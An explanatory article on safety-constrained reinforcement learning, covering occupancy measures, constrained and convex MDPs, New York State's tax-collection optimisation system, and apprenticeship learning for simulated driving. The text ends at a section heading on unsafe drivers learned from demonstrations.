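# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning in driving, cybersecurity and finance, and the limits of cumulative reward

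## Background on rewards, occupancy measures and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The method has succeeded at Go, chess and video games, where only the score matters. Engineers have since tried it on robots, electricity grids, cars and investments, where an agent can earn a high total reward despite behaving in ways nobody would accept. For example, a car that saves two minutes on most journeys but hits a cyclist on one of them may still have a high average reward.

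*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as the highest cumulative reward compatible with safety constraints, both during and after training. The usual tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the sum of rewards as the objective and limits other sums, such as damage or fuel use. Some researchers argue that this is still too narrow because a sum of rewards is the wrong objective for certain tasks, such as driving like a particular human or visiting all parts of a building evenly. We need a little mathematics, mostly about how an agent divides its time, to ask precisely whether real systems in driving, cybersecurity and finance need more general objectives.

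### States, actions and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states S and a set of actions A. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution ρ. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

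Most work in the field gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the cumulative reward of a policy is

V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways a run can turn out. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10, and so the total stays finite even if the process never ends.

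The smallest useful example is a car on an endless two-lane road where nothing ever changes. At each step the car chooses the left or right lane. The example has one state and two actions, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing left.

### The occupancy measure

Instead of describing a policy by what the agent does in each state, one can describe it by where the agent spends its time. This second description is the occupancy measure, which Ying, Guo and colleagues, in *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), write as

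λ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = s, aₖ = a)

with k running over the steps 0, 1, 2 and onwards. For each pair of a state and an action, the formula takes the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step k, discounts it, and adds up over all steps. The factor (1−γ) scales the result so that the entries sum to 1. With γ = 0.9 the first step carries a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081. A state that the agent occupies only at the very start therefore gets a tenth of the total, however long the run.

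These weights form a geometric distribution, which *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) uses to interpret λ as a probability. If we draw a time step at random from this distribution, which favors earlier steps, λ(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step. The toy car chooses the left lane with probability p at every step, so λ(left) = p and λ(right) = 1−p.

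The occupancy measure is useful because cumulative reward takes a very simple form in it. The proof that Milosevic and Scherf give has three steps. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so V(π) equals the discounted sum of the expected rewards at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expected reward at step k is in turn the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times r(s,a). Finally one swaps the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and collects everything that multiplies r(s,a). What collects there is λ(s,a), apart from the scaling factor. Hence

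V(π) = ⟨r,λ⟩ / (1−γ)

where ⟨r,λ⟩ is shorthand for multiplying each reward by the matching share of time and adding up. Suppose that the toy car earns 1 in the left lane and 3 in the right, that p = 0.25 and that γ = 0.9. Then ⟨r,λ⟩ = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, and the cumulative reward is 2.5/0.1 = 25. Some researchers build the factor (1−γ) into the definition of cumulative reward, as Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues do in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), and then the division disappears. The ranking of policies is the same either way, though anyone who sets a numerical limit on a cost has to know which scale it is on.

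So cumulative reward is linear in λ. Each extra hundredth of the agent's time in a given state-action pair adds the same amount of reward, whether it is the first hundredth or the last. An equal mix of two patterns of behaviour earns the average of what each earns alone. The dispute over the limits of cumulative reward depends on this linearity.

### The constrained MDP as a linear program

Not every list of shares is possible. An agent cannot spend half its time at the top of a hill if it reaches the hill only one time in ten. The exact requirement is that, for every state s,

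Σₐ λ(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′)

and that no share is negative. On the left stands the share of time that the agent spends in s. On the right stand the two ways of getting there, which are to start in s or to arrive from somewhere else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the condition as conservation of flow: the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves. For the toy car, with its single state, the equation reduces to the demand that the two shares sum to 1, so any p from 0 to 1 is possible.

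The lists that meet these equations form a convex polytope Λ, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces that contains every weighted average of any two of its points. Finding the best policy of an ordinary MDP then means finding the point of Λ where ⟨r,λ⟩ is largest. Because the objective is linear and Λ has flat faces, this is a linear program, which mathematicians have known how to solve for decades.

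Safety limits fit into the same picture with almost no extra work. Let c(s,a) be a cost, for instance 1 whenever the car is too close to the vehicle in front and 0 otherwise. Expected cumulative cost is a discounted sum just as reward is, so it equals ⟨c,λ⟩/(1−γ), and a limit on it adds one linear inequality to the program:

maximise ⟨r,λ⟩/(1−γ) over λ in Λ, subject to ⟨c,λ⟩/(1−γ) ≤ 0

Ying and colleagues put zero on the right by convention, since the definition of c can absorb any other threshold. Each further limit adds another inequality. The resulting problem is a constrained MDP, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had queues and traffic flows in mind more than robots. The publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one chapter covers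 a single-server queue.

A solution of the program is a list of shares of time, and an agent needs a rule for acting. The step back is a division:

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σₐ′ λ(s,a′)

If braking at a certain junction accounts for 0.06 of the total occupancy and accelerating there accounts for 0.02, the policy brakes there with probability 0.75. The formula is undefined for a state with zero occupancy, because it would divide zero by zero. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, allow any action in such states because the agent never reaches them. Zahavy and colleagues make all actions equally likely there. Neither choice does any harm within the model. But the model is never quite right for a real car, which may reach a state that the program treats as unreachable, so it matters what the policy does there.

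Constrained MDPs differ from ordinary ones in two ways. The first is that their best policy may have to be random. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and the course notes *Linear programming formulation* explain why every corner of Λ corresponds to a deterministic policy. At a corner, λ has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints. The flow equations supply one constraint per state, and if the agent may start in any state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one. An ordinary MDP therefore always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A cost limit adds a constraint, which allows one more positive entry, so the best policy may have to mix two actions in some state. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's result that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may be randomised.

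The best policy under constraints also depends on where runs start. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be the best from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay stress that this no longer holds under constraints. A limit on expected cost applies to the average over starting states, so a policy can exceed the limit from one state if its cost from the others is low enough. If high-cost starting states become more frequent, the old policy may break the limit, and the designer has to solve the problem again.

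The constraint described so far limits expected cost, which is an average over many runs, so a limit of one violation per run allows nine clean runs and one with ten violations. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes limits on a discounted or average cost from limits on the probability that the total goes too high, and both from instantaneous limits, which apply at every step. A hard constraint, such as a minimum distance to the next car at every moment of every run, is an instantaneous limit. The review also lists several definitions of a safe agent that do not agree. By one definition, a safe agent never enters a state that humans have labelled unsafe. By another, it can always get from any state it visits to any other, so no mistake is final. A claim that a system "satisfies safety constraints" therefore means little unless it specifies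 the kind of constraint.

### Objectives that are not linear

What Ying and colleagues study is the same program with the straight lines taken out:

maximise f(λ) over λ in Λ, subject to g(λ) ≤ 0

Here f is any concave function and g any convex one. A function is concave if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, which then looks like a dome. It is convex if the line never passes below the graph, which then looks like a bowl. A linear function is both, so ordinary and constrained MDPs remain special cases. These shapes are required for practical reasons. On a dome, a point higher than everything around it is the highest anywhere, and if two patterns of behaviour both satisfy a convex limit, so does every blend of them.

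This problem is called a convex constrained MDP, or a convex MDP when there is no limit g. Terminology varies between papers. Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex function, while Ying and colleagues maximise a concave one, which is equivalent after a change of sign. Other researchers use the terms "concave" or "general" utilities.

Ying and colleagues give two examples. The first is apprenticeship learning with a safety limit. The agent has no reward function, only demonstrations by an expert, which yield an occupancy measure λₑ. The objective is f(λ) = −dist(λ,λₑ), the negative distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's, so closer imitation scores higher. The safety limit is an ordinary constraint on expected cost. In the second example, the constraint is non-linear instead of the objective. The agent maximises a plain cumulative reward but has to keep its occupancy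 measure within a distance d₀ of a given set, which may represent a single policy that engineers already know to be safe. A problem can therefore fall outside the classical framework through its objective or its constraint, and each is worth checking separately.

### A car that should copy an expert

Back on the two-lane road, suppose that an expert driver spends 70% of the time in the left lane and 30% in the right, and that the car should do the same. Can a reward function bring this about? Let the car earn r(left) in the left lane and r(right) in the right. Then

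⟨r,λ⟩ = r(right) + [r(left) − r(right)] p

This is a straight line in p, so no choice of the two rewards makes the 70/30 split the unique optimum. If the left lane has the higher reward, the line rises and the best policy is p = 1. If the right lane has the higher reward, the line falls and the best policy is p = 0. If the rewards are equal, the line is flat and every p is optimal, so 0.7 is no better than 0.2. Setting the rewards in the expert's own proportions, 7 for the left lane and 3 for the right, gives 3 + 4p, which is highest when the car always stays in the left lane.

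Now take the squared distance between the car's shares and the expert's as the thing to keep small. The left-lane shares differ by p − 0.7 and the right-lane shares by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two squares add up to 2(p − 0.7)², and the objective is

f(p) = −2(p − 0.7)²

This function peaks at p = 0.7, where f = 0. Always driving on the left scores −0.18 and always driving on the right scores −0.98. The function makes the expert's split the unique optimum, which no reward could do.

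Suppose a safety limit allows the car to use the left lane at most half the time, perhaps because emergency vehicles need it. This constraint, g(p) = p − 0.5 ≤ 0, is linear, the kind a constrained MDP already handles. The objective is still increasing at p = 0.5, so the best permitted policy is p = 0.5, which is as close to the expert as the limit allows. Its objective value is −2 × 0.04 = −0.08.

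Under this limit, a plain reward for using the left lane also leads to p = 0.5, because the car uses that lane as much as the limit allows. The two methods give the same result only because of where the limit is set. If it were raised to 90%, the reward-driven car would move to p = 0.9, while the imitating car would stop at 0.7.

This argument does not depend on the road being so simple. Zahavy and colleagues prove that there are MDPs and convex objectives for which no reward on states and actions has the same set of optimal policies. Their proof uses the geometric reason given earlier, that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy but some of these objectives do not. The result covers rewards that stay fixed over time, and it shows that such objectives exist, but not how often engineers encounter them.

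### The claim about driving, cybersecurity and finance

In the introduction to their paper at the 2023 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Ying and colleagues list tasks that go beyond cumulative reward, including apprenticeship learning and state marginal matching, in which the agent's distribution of visited states should match a chosen target. They write that in "many safety-critical applications of convex MDP problems" the agent must also obey safety constraints, and they name autonomous driving, cybersecurity and financial management. They add that classical constrained MDPs do not directly apply to the general convex problem because they assume a linear objective and linear constraints, which is why they propose their own algorithm.

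Ying and colleagues cite one work for each of the three fields. For autonomous driving, they cite *A general safety framework for learning-based control in uncertain robotic systems* by Jaime Fisac and colleagues (2018); for cybersecurity, *Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* by Xiangyuan Zhang and colleagues (2019); and for financial management, *Optimizing debt collections using constrained reinforcement learning* by Naoki Abe and colleagues (2010). When citing them, Ying and colleagues do not specify which objective in each work is concave or which limit is convex. The following sections examine the three works in turn, along with other systems from the same fields, starting with debt collection.

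## Tax collection in New York State

The work that Ying and colleagues cite for financial management is about collecting unpaid taxes. New York's Department of Taxation and Finance collects more than $1 billion a year from people and companies who owe back taxes. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that the department and IBM built to decide which debtors to pursue, and how, when and through which office. Department officials and the IBM team later described the system's first year in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012).

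Before the system existed, managers routed cases by rules of thumb, such as sending every business debt above a certain amount to field agents. Many of those businesses would have paid after a phone call, which costs far less than a visit. Other cases needed a visit but stayed in the call centre until the debtor had gone out of business. Within the call centre, every case went through the same sequence of escalating measures. A first-time debtor with a long record of paying therefore got the same treatment as a chronic delinquent, which Miller and colleagues considered unfair as well as wasteful.

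### Why a warrant is worth issuing

Under New York law the department must file a tax warrant, a lien against the debtor, before it can seize anything. The warrant then allows it to serve a levy, a legal notice that requires a third party such as a bank to hand over the debtor's money. A warrant may bring in nothing on the day the department issues it, so a program that counted only immediate receipts would rarely choose one. Some debtors pay once they face a warrant, and Miller and colleagues credit warrants with more than $250 million a year, but much of a warrant's value comes from the levy it permits later.

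Tax collection fits naturally into a Markov decision process. The state of a case consists of about 200 features, including the total debt, the tax paid last year, the office that holds the case and whether a warrant is in force. The actions are to write, call, issue a warrant, levy, take money from wages, visit, move the case to another office, or do nothing. The reward is the dollars collected.

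Suppose a levy would bring in $1,000 one step after a warrant, and γ = 0.9. The warrant is then worth $900 today, more than a phone call that would bring in $600 at once. If the staff have time to levy only half of the debtors under warrant, and the other half pay nothing, the warrant is worth $450 on average, less than the call. So the value of an action today depends on the staff hours available later, and an agency that ignores limits on staff time while learning these values will get them wrong.

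In *DECODE*, Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026) compared planning one month ahead with planning six months ahead in a simulated population of delinquent borrowers. The longer horizon raised two programs' scores, measured as a percentage of the best achievable result, by 15 to 17 percentage points. They chose this environment because planning ahead helps there, so the size of the gain does not carry over to a real agency.

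### Hours, caps and rules

The system must work within the staff hours of each office, daily caps on particular actions, and legal and business rules. Abe and colleagues publish the caps and the average hours each kind of action takes. The call centre has 225 staff hours a day, and the last column of the table below shows how many actions of each kind its staff could complete in a day if they did nothing else.

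| Action | Hours per action | Daily cap | Number possible in 225 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.01 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Phone call | 0.14 | 2,000 | 1,607 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Taking money from wages | 0.01 | 10 | 22,500 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

At 0.14 hours a call, the centre's 225 hours allow about 1,607 calls, so it runs out of time before reaching the cap of 2,000. For letters and warrants, it reaches the cap first. District offices also have limits on both hours and new cases. One office has 30 hours a day, enough for 48 field visits at 0.625 hours each, and accepts at most 45 new cases a day. Moving a case takes no time, but the case will use hours in the office that receives it, and the look-ahead accounts for this.

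Users at the department wrote a catalogue of about 300 rules, and a separate program applies them to each case and marks every action as allowed or forbidden. One rule forbids a levy without a warrant in force, and another forbids sending a letter to a debtor who has an active promise to pay. These are hard constraints, so a forbidden action stays forbidden regardless of its expected revenue. The limits on hours are less strict than they appear, because 0.14 hours is an average from past records and a day of long calls can exceed the limits.

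### A limit for every day

The standard constrained MDP limits the discounted sum of costs over a whole run, but staff time needs a limit for each day. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a budget of 225 hours a day adds up to 225/(1 − 0.9) = 2,250 discounted hours. A plan could satisfy that limit by using all 2,250 hours on the first day and none afterwards, even though the call centre has only 225 hours that day.

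Abe and colleagues therefore wanted the limits to hold at all times. Their version is

E[ c(s,π(s)) ] ≤ B′

where c(s,π(s)) is the cost of the action that the policy chooses in state s, the average runs over the current population of taxpayers, and B′ is the amount of the resource available in one period. To justify it they assume that the mix of cases stays the same from one period to the next, on the grounds that collecting from some debtors now will not much change the overall population. The department can then estimate the mix from its records and check the limit without forecasting anything.

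Under that assumption, the new limit becomes a linear inequality of the kind a constrained MDP already has. If a share μ(s) of cases is in state s at every step, the occupancy measure is λ(s,a) = μ(s)π(a|s), and the limit is ⟨c,λ⟩ ≤ B′. The new and old limits differ only when the mix of cases shifts, which is also when an estimate of the mix from old records becomes inaccurate.

Some shift seems likely, because a policy that issues fewer warrants leaves fewer cases under warrant, and debtors may change their behaviour if they discover what earns them lenient treatment. Research on lending has begun to model such reactions. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) treats lending as a process in which each decision changes applicants' later wealth and behaviour, and criticises the ordinary MDP for leaving this feedback out.

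### Constrained advantage updating

The learning algorithm builds on the quantity Q(s,a), the expected cumulative reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The time between actions varies from case to case, so Abe and colleagues adapted a method by Baird, advantage updating, that compares actions per unit of time:

A(s,a) = [ Q(s,a) − maxₐ′ Q(s,a′) ] / Δt

Here Δt is the time until the next decision. If a warrant is worth $900, a call is worth $600 and the next decision is 30 days away, the call has an advantage of −$10 a day. The warrant has an advantage of zero because it is the best action.

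The training data are the histories of a couple of hundred thousand taxpayers, with five to ten snapshots of each.

1. It divides the money received after each snapshot by the time to the next one. A regression program splits the taxpayers into segments and estimates, for each segment, how much each action adds. These estimates are the first version of A.
2. A linear program allocates actions to the segments so that the total estimated advantage is as high as the limits permit. The advantage of the action allocated in a state becomes the first estimate of the state's value, V.
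3. For each snapshot the algorithm computes a target, which is the advantage of the allocated action plus [r + γ^Δt V(next state) − V(current state)]/Δt. It moves the old estimate of A part of the way towards this target, by a fraction 1/k in round k.
4. The regression program fits new segments and new estimates to the updated figures. The linear program allocates actions again, and the algorithm adjusts V to match and shifts the advantages so that the allocated action's advantage moves towards zero.
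5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. Each round carries the value of later payments one step further back, from the levy to the warrant that made it possible.

Ordinary advantage updating would assign each taxpayer the action with the highest estimated advantage. The constrained version instead allocates actions across the whole population during learning, so V reflects what the department has the resources to do next.

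The linear program is short. Let M(x,a) be the number of taxpayers in segment x who receive action a, R(x,a) the estimated gain per taxpayer, and C(x,a) the cost in hours. The program is to

maximise Σ R(x,a) M(x,a), subject to Σ C(x,a) M(x,a) ≤ B and, for each segment x, Σₐ M(x,a) = size of x

with one inequality for each resource. Doing nothing counts as an action, so everyone in a segment receives exactly one. The policy takes action a in segment x with probability M(x,a) divided by the size of x.

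In a hypothetical example with two segments of 1,000 debtors each, a call adds $60 in the first segment and $40 in the second. The best plan calls everyone in the first segment, which takes 140 of the 225 staff hours, and uses the other 85 hours to call 607 people in the second. Each debtor in the second segment gets a call with probability 0.607, because constraints can make randomisation necessary. One more staff hour would allow about seven more calls at $40 each, adding about $286. This value of an extra hour is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

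The deployed system produced similar splits. In one segment of call-centre cases without a warrant, the debtors had paid tax the year before but not recently, still owed a substantial sum and looked able to pay. The system sent 201 of these cases to district offices and recommended no action for the other 1,424. Abe and colleagues attribute the split to limited office resources.

### Tests on old records

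Before launch, Abe and colleagues could test a new policy only on records from the old one. They corrected for this by multiplying each observed reward by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. If staff used to call a certain type of debtor 20% of the time and the new policy would call 60% of the time, the reward for each recorded call is multiplied by three. The new policy clearly beat the old one by this estimate, and the margin grew over six rounds of learning.

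The method has two weaknesses here. It keeps the states that the old policy led to, so it measures the effect of changing individual decisions rather than of running the new policy for years. It also requires the records to contain whatever guided the staff. If agents visited debtors who had sounded evasive on the phone, but nobody recorded the evasiveness, visits would look less effective than they are because they went to the hardest cases.

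Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured this kind of error in simulated debt collection, where the true value of each policy is known. When hidden factors influenced which debtors staff contacted, the standard estimators undervalued a policy of field visits by about a fifth. They also tended to agree with each other despite this error, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. Estimates from a small set of randomly chosen actions avoided the large error, but their uncertainty ranges were about three times as wide. The simulation does not reproduce any real portfolio and cannot be used to determine the size or direction of the error in the New York estimate.

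Better evidence for the algorithm itself comes from two data sets unrelated to tax, one on charity appeals by post and one on marketing by the department store Saks Fifth Avenue. Abe and colleagues invented resource limits for both and compared applying them throughout learning with applying them only at the end, when allocating actions. Applying the limits throughout did better in the later rounds on both data sets. On the charity data, its final lead was about 4% of the historical policy's reward, small but statistically very clear. These scores also came from reweighted historical records, so they have the same weaknesses as the New York estimate.

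### The first year

The system went live in December 2009. Collections in 2010 were $83 million (8.22%) higher than in 2009, compared with usual growth of 2 to 4% a year. Miller and colleagues attribute $40–50 million of the first year's increase to the system and expect $120–150 million over three years. Usual growth on a base of about $1.01 billion would be $20–40 million, which leaves $43–63 million for the system, a little more than they attribute to it. They give the original three-year target as $90 million in the abstract and $99 million in the text. All of these estimates of the benefit far exceed the roughly $4 million that the state had invested.

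These results compare one year with the next. No group of similar debtors stayed under the old rules, so the effect of the system cannot be separated from the effects of other changes in 2010. Miller and colleagues argue that several of those changes should have held revenue down. In 2009 a new programme had required banks to match their account holders against the state's list of debtors, which produced a burst of levies that was not expected to recur. Staff numbers fell in 2010, and the department had forecast a rise in revenue of only 3%. These are good reasons to think that the system helped, but they do not establish by how much. Annual totals can also change substantially on their own. According to the New York State Tax Department's *Department operations* page, tax debt collected fell from $1.6 billion in the 2019–20 fiscal year to $1.3 billion in the next, then rose to $1.7 billion.

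The department issued 9% fewer warrants and collected 22% more per warrant; it served 3% fewer levies and collected 11% more per levy. Total revenue from warrants therefore rose by about 11% (0.91 × 1.22 ≈ 1.11). Dropping the least productive warrants would have raised the average per warrant, but not the total. The increase is consistent with better targeting, though a recovering economy could have contributed.

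### An ordinary reward with linear limits

The New York system maximises dollars collected, with later dollars discounted. This is a cumulative reward, which is linear in the occupancy measure λ. The department had no expert to imitate and no target for how its cases should be spread across states. The limits are also linear, because hours and caps are sums over state-action pairs and a legal rule sets particular entries of λ to zero. Abe and colleagues say that their method would not follow naturally from the general theory of constrained MDPs, but the difference is in when a limit applies, and each limit is still linear.

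The case supports the claim by Ying and colleagues that financial systems need constraints, but it does not support their claim that these systems need a nonlinear objective. Only the rules protect people. Most of the constraints reflect limited staff hours, so they are safety constraints only in a loose sense.

Three later systems in the same line of business are similar, and all pursue a sum of money over time. In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) formulate the choice of which customers get coupons at the ride-hailing company Lyft directly as a linear program over the occupancy measure, with spending caps, forbidden state-action pairs and minimum shares for each customer group. On held-out records, they estimate 19% more long-term customer value than under the company's past policy, and 8% more than under a policy that considers only immediate gains. *Reinforcement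 Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes a system that a large financial institution uses to set discounts for debtors who settle, with rewards based on predicted lifetime value. In *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025) adjust credit-card limits at Advanzia Bank to maximise profit.

### Fairness to debtors

A reward in dollars does not measure how collection affects the debtor. The department presents its results as good for taxpayers as well. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011), a summary that reuses the 2010 paper's title, reports that 35,000 fewer people faced warrants or levies. That is a benefit, since a warrant does harm even when no levy follows. It has the force of a court judgment, and since July 2025, according to the title insurer Stewart, the state has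 filed warrants in a public database that anyone can search by name. But the reduction was a by-product of maximizing revenue, and the same algorithm would have issued more warrants if they had brought in more money within the limits.

Whether gentler treatment recovers more money may also depend on the debtor. In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a collection policy on microloan data, where the harsh actions included telling borrowers' social contacts about the debt. The learned policies used harsh actions 49% or 60% less often, depending on whether they optimised each instalment or the whole loan. They worked better than the original harsh strategy for borrowers from good socio-economic backgrounds who missed payments at particular stages of the loan, but the original strategy recovered more from everyone else. A lender that maximised recovery for each type of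 borrower would therefore treat some better-off borrowers more gently and continue to treat poor borrowers harshly. Human collectors can treat debtors unfairly too. *'Not fair and reasonable'* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports the verdict of Australia's Tax Ombudsman, quoted in the title, on how the country's tax office treats people who owe it money.

An agency could add fairness as another limit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for loan approvals and requires the limit to hold at every step, as the New York system does for staff hours. Many such limits are linear. A rule that at most 5% of low-income cases may face a levy in any period compares two sums of entries of λ, so a constrained MDP can include it directly. A rule that low-income debtors may face levies no more often than other debtors is also linear if the size of each group is fixed. If levies push people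 into the low-income group, the group sizes depend on the policy, and the rule compares two ratios that both change with λ. The set of policies that satisfy the rule may then not be convex, so even the broader framework of Ying and colleagues would not cover it.

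## Learning to drive from demonstrations

Driving has no obvious reward, unlike debt collection, where the reward is the money collected. A driver balances many factors, such as speed, following distance and choice of lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each factor should get. Engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng propose showing the car how to drive instead, as one would with a teenager. This approach, apprenticeship learning, is the first task that Ying and colleagues list as going beyond cumulative reward.

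Abbeel and Ng match the expert's average behavior over the whole drive. Replaying the expert's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time, and copying the expert's action in each state works only in states the expert has visited.

### Feature expectations

They describe each state s by a list of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the expert is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a reward w\*·φ(s), which is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights w\*. The feature expectations of a policy π are its discounted feature totals:

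Φ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

The cumulative reward of π is then w\*·Φ(π). If Φ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations Φₑ, then for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the cumulative rewards of learner and expert differ by at most ε. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward.

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows.

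1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. These weights are a guess at the expert's reward.
3. If the margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), adds this policy to the collection and returns to step 2.

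This is the max-margin version. A simpler projection version tracks a single point, the best blend of feature expectations so far. It uses the vector from that point to Φₑ as the weights w, finds the best policy for those weights, and draws a line from the point to the new policy's feature expectations. The point on this line closest to Φₑ becomes the new blend.

On the two-lane road from the introduction, with one feature per lane and totals scaled to shares of time, the expert is at (0.7, 0.3), with the left lane first. Suppose the algorithm starts with a car that always drives on the right, at (0, 1). The arrow from there to the expert is (0.7, −0.7), which rewards the left lane and penalises the right, so the next policy always drives on the left, at (1, 0). The line between the two policies passes through (0.7, 0.3), so the algorithm stops and returns a mixture of them. Before each trip,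 the car chooses the left lane with probability 0.7 and the right lane otherwise, then stays in that lane for the whole trip. The averages match the expert's, though no single trip resembles the expert's driving. A car that chose its lane afresh at every step, with the same probabilities, would have the same occupancy measure as the mixture.

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also give a number of demonstrations sufficient to estimate Φₑ. With 15 features, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough, even in the worst case, to ensure with 95% probability that the learner loses at most 0.1 in average reward per step, where rewards range from −1 to 1. On a simulated 128 × 128 grid, the learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying required.

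### Five driving styles on a simulated highway

In the driving experiment, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side, and leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five features record the car's position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, or 1,200 time steps. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while in the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. In two others, the driver kept to the right-hand side, leaving the road to avoid cars in one and returning to it to hit them in the other. In the last, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

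The table gives shares of time, with the expert's figure before the learner's.

| Style | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% / 0.01% | 13.3% / 9.0% | 20.3% / 22.9% | 59.8% / 60.4% | 6.6% / 7.6% |
| Nasty | 11.7% / 13.3% | 6.3% / 10.5% | 46.7% / 32.0% | 47.0% / 57.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Right lane, nice | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% | 70.6% / 74.5% | 29.1% / 25.5% |
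| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% / 5.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% | 29.1% / 26.7% | 70.6% / 73.3% |
| Middle lane | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The learner clearly picked up all five styles, and the inferred weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver, +0.234 for the nasty one and only +0.009 for the middle-lane driver, who crashed often but was indifferent to collisions. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the results against, so the evidence consists of these averages and videos.

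They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style, then picked one policy by inspection instead of using the mixture. Every learner in the table was therefore trained on an ordinary cumulative reward. Such a reward was enough to reproduce each driver's priorities, but not always the driver's exact habits. The nasty expert spent almost equal time in the middle and right lanes, while its imitator spent nearly twice as much time in the right lane as in the middle.

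*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) later used a few demonstrations to set the trade-offs for a robotic car in a parking lot. Companies have since combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Why the objective is nonlinear

Feature expectations, like cumulative reward, are linear in the occupancy measure, but the distance to the expert is not. The objective

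f(λ) = −‖Φ(π) − Φₑ‖

is a concave function that peaks where the averages match. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, it becomes the distance between λ and the expert's λₑ, up to scale, which is the objective that Ying and colleagues use.

The nonlinearity comes from not knowing the reward. The distance equals the most by which the learner could fall short of the expert under any weights w of length at most 1, so minimising it limits the learner's shortfall for every reward of this form. If Abbeel and Ng knew the true weights w\*, they could maximise w\*·Φ(π) as an ordinary MDP and do at least as well as the expert. They match the expert in order to earn the expert's unknown reward. Ying and colleagues make closeness to the expert the goal itself, which a fixed reward may be unable to express.

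Matching 15 averages takes much less data than matching the share of time in every state, but many different ways of driving have the same averages. Suppose it is foggy half the time, and the expert drives fast in clear weather and slowly in fog. A learner that drives slowly in clear weather and fast in fog has the same averages for "fast" and "foggy". If the true reward depends on each feature separately, the two drivers are equally good. In reality the combination of speed and fog is dangerous, and the learner can account for it only if someone adds a feature for driving fast in fog. Matching the full occupancy measure would rule this learner out if the state includes speed and fog.

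### How safe demonstrations can produce an unsafe driver

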